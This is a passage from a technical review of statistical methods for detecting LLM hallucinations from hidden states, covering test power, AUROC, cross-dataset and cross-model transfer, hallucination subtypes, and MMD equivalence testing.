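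The table shows how many answers a t-test on a single score needs to detect a difference with 80% power at the 0.05 level, and how well the score separates individual answers.

| Difference between groups, in standard deviations | Answers per group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.760 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 0.638 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 0.528 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 | 0.506 |

A very consistent difference can also have nothing to do with truth. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi et al., 2026) reports two average shifts in the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B. The shift from a question without an answer to the same question with its correct answer had a signal-to-noise ratio of 27, compared with 10 for the shift from wrong answers to the correct one. The first shift was more consistent, but it reflected the presence of an answer, right or wrong. When used to choose answers on the multiple-choice benchmark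 ARC-Challenge, its direction gave an accuracy of 27.6%, close to guessing among four options, while the direction of the second shift gave 66.5%.

The raw MMD doesn't measure usefulness either. In the earlier examples, a shift of one standard deviation along one axis gave a squared MMD of 0.177 in one dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, the same shift gave 0.000074 with one kernel and 1 with another. The AUROC along that axis is 0.76 in every case. Layers also differ in scale, and with a linear kernel, doubling every coordinate quadruples the squared MMD. Yao and colleagues choose layers by a score that divides the squared distance between the group means by the total variance within the groups. This corrects for scale, but irrelevant coordinates still lower the score.

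A study should therefore report several other results beside the p-value:

- the AUROC of the witness function on held-out questions, with a confidence interval from resampling whole questions
- the AUROC of simple baselines on the same questions, such as answer length, task type and wording
- separate results for each task and dataset, since pooling can inflate them, as *Grounding Probes* (2026) acknowledges of its own headline figures
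- the share of flagged answers that would really be hallucinated in normal use.

The share of flagged answers that are hallucinated can be low even for a fairly good detector. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, a detector with an AUROC of 0.76 that flags 10% of truthful answers will catch about 39% of hallucinated ones. If 5% of all answers are hallucinated, only 17% of the flagged answers will be hallucinated.

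### Does the difference recur in new data?

Lee and colleagues found nearly perpendicular mean shifts across datasets, which suggests that truthful and hallucinated states may differ in every dataset but in a different direction each time. If so, the two-sample test would give a significant result on each dataset, but a detector trained on one would fail on the next.

The table lists results on datasets that the detectors were not trained on. Some of these results come from *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026), which looks for wrong steps in a model's reasoning.

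| Study | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues, five detectors | RAGTruth | SQuAD | 0.48–0.55 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu, their own probe | One of six datasets | Each of the other five | 0.31–0.73 |
| Yao and colleagues, MIND (another trained probe) | Three general datasets | BioASQ (biomedical) | 0.46–0.63 |
| Yao and colleagues, SAPLMA | Three general datasets | BioASQ (biomedical) | 0.55–0.64 |
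| Yao and colleagues, QAOD | Three general datasets | BioASQ (biomedical) | 0.72–0.78 |
| *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, stronger of two detectors | All datasets but one | The remaining one | 0.59–0.91 |

In the study by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 26 of the 30 transfers scored between 0.45 and 0.60. These figures may be too pessimistic, because in the same comparison the probe scored only 0.640 when trained and tested on HaluEval, far below its main result of 0.96 on that benchmark.

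QAOD scored 11 to 19 points above the best competing probe for each of the four models, which is evidence that some signal carries over. But with Qwen3-14B, a version that used only the question's hidden state scored 0.711 on BioASQ, compared with 0.661 for the answer's state and 0.767 for QAOD. Part of the signal that carries over may therefore reflect how hard the question is for the model.

Whether a direction transfers also depends on how similar the tasks are. Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction from ARC-Challenge worked on school-level subjects in the MMLU benchmark but not on TruthfulQA. In two of the three models they compared, the directions from these benchmarks were nearly perpendicular, with absolute cosines below 0.15.

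Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, report that their probes generalise to out-of-distribution model outputs, which they evaluated using the hidden states of smaller open models. Generalising to text from an unfamiliar model differs from generalising to an unfamiliar kind of question.

Moving a detector from one model's hidden states to another's usually fails. *CHORD* (2026) tried this with three detectors and three models of about 8 billion parameters, and the AUROCs fell to near chance. This is unsurprising, because a given coordinate need not have the same meaning in two separately trained models. Truthful and hallucinated states may still differ in the second model, which a researcher can check by repeating the two-sample test there.

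### Hallucinations may be a mixture of kinds

One reason for poor transfer may be that "hallucinated" covers answers that arise in different ways. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of 12 models, then blocked the model's attention to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". For some answers the probe's prediction changed, so it relied on information flowing from the question. For others the prediction stayed the same, and it changed little even when Luo and colleagues removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone, so the probe must have relied on the answer itself.

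The definition depends on the probe, whose classification will change more easily for an answer near its threshold than for one far from it. However, the distribution of the question's measured influence on the probe had two separate peaks, one near zero, which fits two kinds of evidence better than a gradual scale.

Question-dependent answers were more often correct and concerned better-known subjects. A second classifier could tell them from the other answers using the hidden states, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93. If the truthful group contains more question-dependent answers, a two-sample test could therefore find a significant difference even if truth made no difference within either set. Truth probably does make some difference, since using a specialised probe for each set raised the AUROC for detecting hallucinations by 2 to 4 points over a single probe in the main comparison.

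*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations into two kinds. A model that generates the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago relies on a strong association between the two names, which can also lead it to correct answers about him. A model with no information about a person may instead produce a plausible city. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the subject's name and called a hallucination "associated" if this changed the model's output more than it did on average for correct answers.

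For LLaMA-3-8B, existing detection methods separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but AUROCs for associated hallucinations were only 0.48 to 0.69. Some of this gap arises because the labelling selects associated hallucinations for their internal resemblance to correct answers. The gap is still a problem in practice, because a detector that detects missing knowledge will fail to flag a confident false association.

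Because only 16% of the hallucinations were associated, a two-sample test on all of them would hide this problem. Even if the associated ones had exactly the same hidden-state distribution as correct answers, the MMD for the whole group would still be 84% of the MMD for unassociated hallucinations alone, and the result could be highly significant.

The proportions also change with the questions. Associated hallucinations made up about 29% of all hallucinations on the most popular subjects, but only about 1% on the least popular. If different kinds shift the hidden states in different directions, a new mix can reverse the average shift. For example, if one kind moves a coordinate up by 1 and the other moves it down by 1, the average shift is +0.4 in a dataset with 70% of the first kind and −0.4 in a dataset with 30%. A probe trained on the first dataset would then tend to score below chance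 on the second. A change in mix could explain why the probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on RAGTruth reached only 0.307 on HaluBench, though they did not test for this. It could also have contributed to the reversal between the two versions of the prompt-distance method.

### Failing to reject does not show sameness

A test with too little power can miss a real difference, so failing to reject the null hypothesis is not evidence that the two distributions are the same.

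To obtain evidence of similarity, Liu and Gandy reverse the hypotheses:

$$H_0: \text{MMD}(p,q) \ge \theta, \qquad H_1: \text{MMD}(p,q) < \theta.$$

The margin $\theta$ is the smallest difference the researcher considers meaningful. Rejecting $H_0$ is now evidence that the distributions differ by less than $\theta$, and the significance level limits the risk of wrongly declaring them equivalent.

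The test must allow for the distance between each sample and the distribution it came from. Let $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ be the two samples treated as distributions. Because the MMD is a distance, it obeys the triangle inequality:

$$\text{MMD}(p,q) \le \text{MMD}(p,\hat p) + \text{MMD}(\hat p,\hat q) + \text{MMD}(\hat q,q).$$

The middle term is the square root of the biased estimate. If the true MMD is at least $\theta$, then $\theta - \text{MMD}(\hat p,\hat q)$ can't exceed the sum of the two outer terms. The test therefore declares equivalence when

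$$\theta - \text{MMD}(\hat p,\hat q) > \eta_{1-\alpha},$$

where $\eta_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that this sum exceeds with probability $\alpha$.

A bootstrap estimates $\eta_{1-\alpha}$. The researcher resamples each group with replacement, computes the MMD between each resample and its original sample, and adds the two values. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of the sum. The method assumes that the two samples are independent of each other, an assumption that fails when they contain paired answers to the same questions.

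Liu and Gandy also describe a version based on a normal approximation. It has more power, but it produces too many false findings of equivalence when the margin is small, because the estimate's distribution is far from normal when the true MMD is near zero. In an experiment with 784-dimensional images of handwritten digits, this version exceeded its nominal error rate, but the bootstrap version did not.

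To choose the margin, Liu and Gandy start from the power they want:

$$\theta = \theta' + \eta_{1-\alpha} + \eta_{1-\beta}.$$

With this margin, the test declares equivalence with probability at least $1-\beta$ whenever the true MMD is at most $\theta'$. The experiments used $\theta' = 0$ and $\beta = 0.2$, so the test should declare identical distributions equivalent at least 80% of the time. For the MMD, the margin was larger than necessary, and the actual rate was close to 100%.

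A margin chosen this way depends on the amount of data, and in high dimensions it can be far too wide. In the 4,096-dimensional example with 300 answers per group and the median bandwidth, the margin is about 0.15. Two groups whose means lay 15 standard deviations apart on one axis would have an MMD of about 0.13, so they would count as equivalent even though that axis alone would separate them almost perfectly.

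The margin should instead correspond to a difference that matters. Ruling out any shift that would give an AUROC of 0.6 along a known axis requires a margin of about 0.003 in this example, and the bootstrap test then needs nearly half a million answers per group. It is more realistic to fix one direction using other data and test whether the two groups' means along it are equivalent. Two one-sided tests, the standard method, need about 135 answers per group to rule out a shift of that size with 80% power when the means are equal. The conclusion then covers only the means along the chosen direction.
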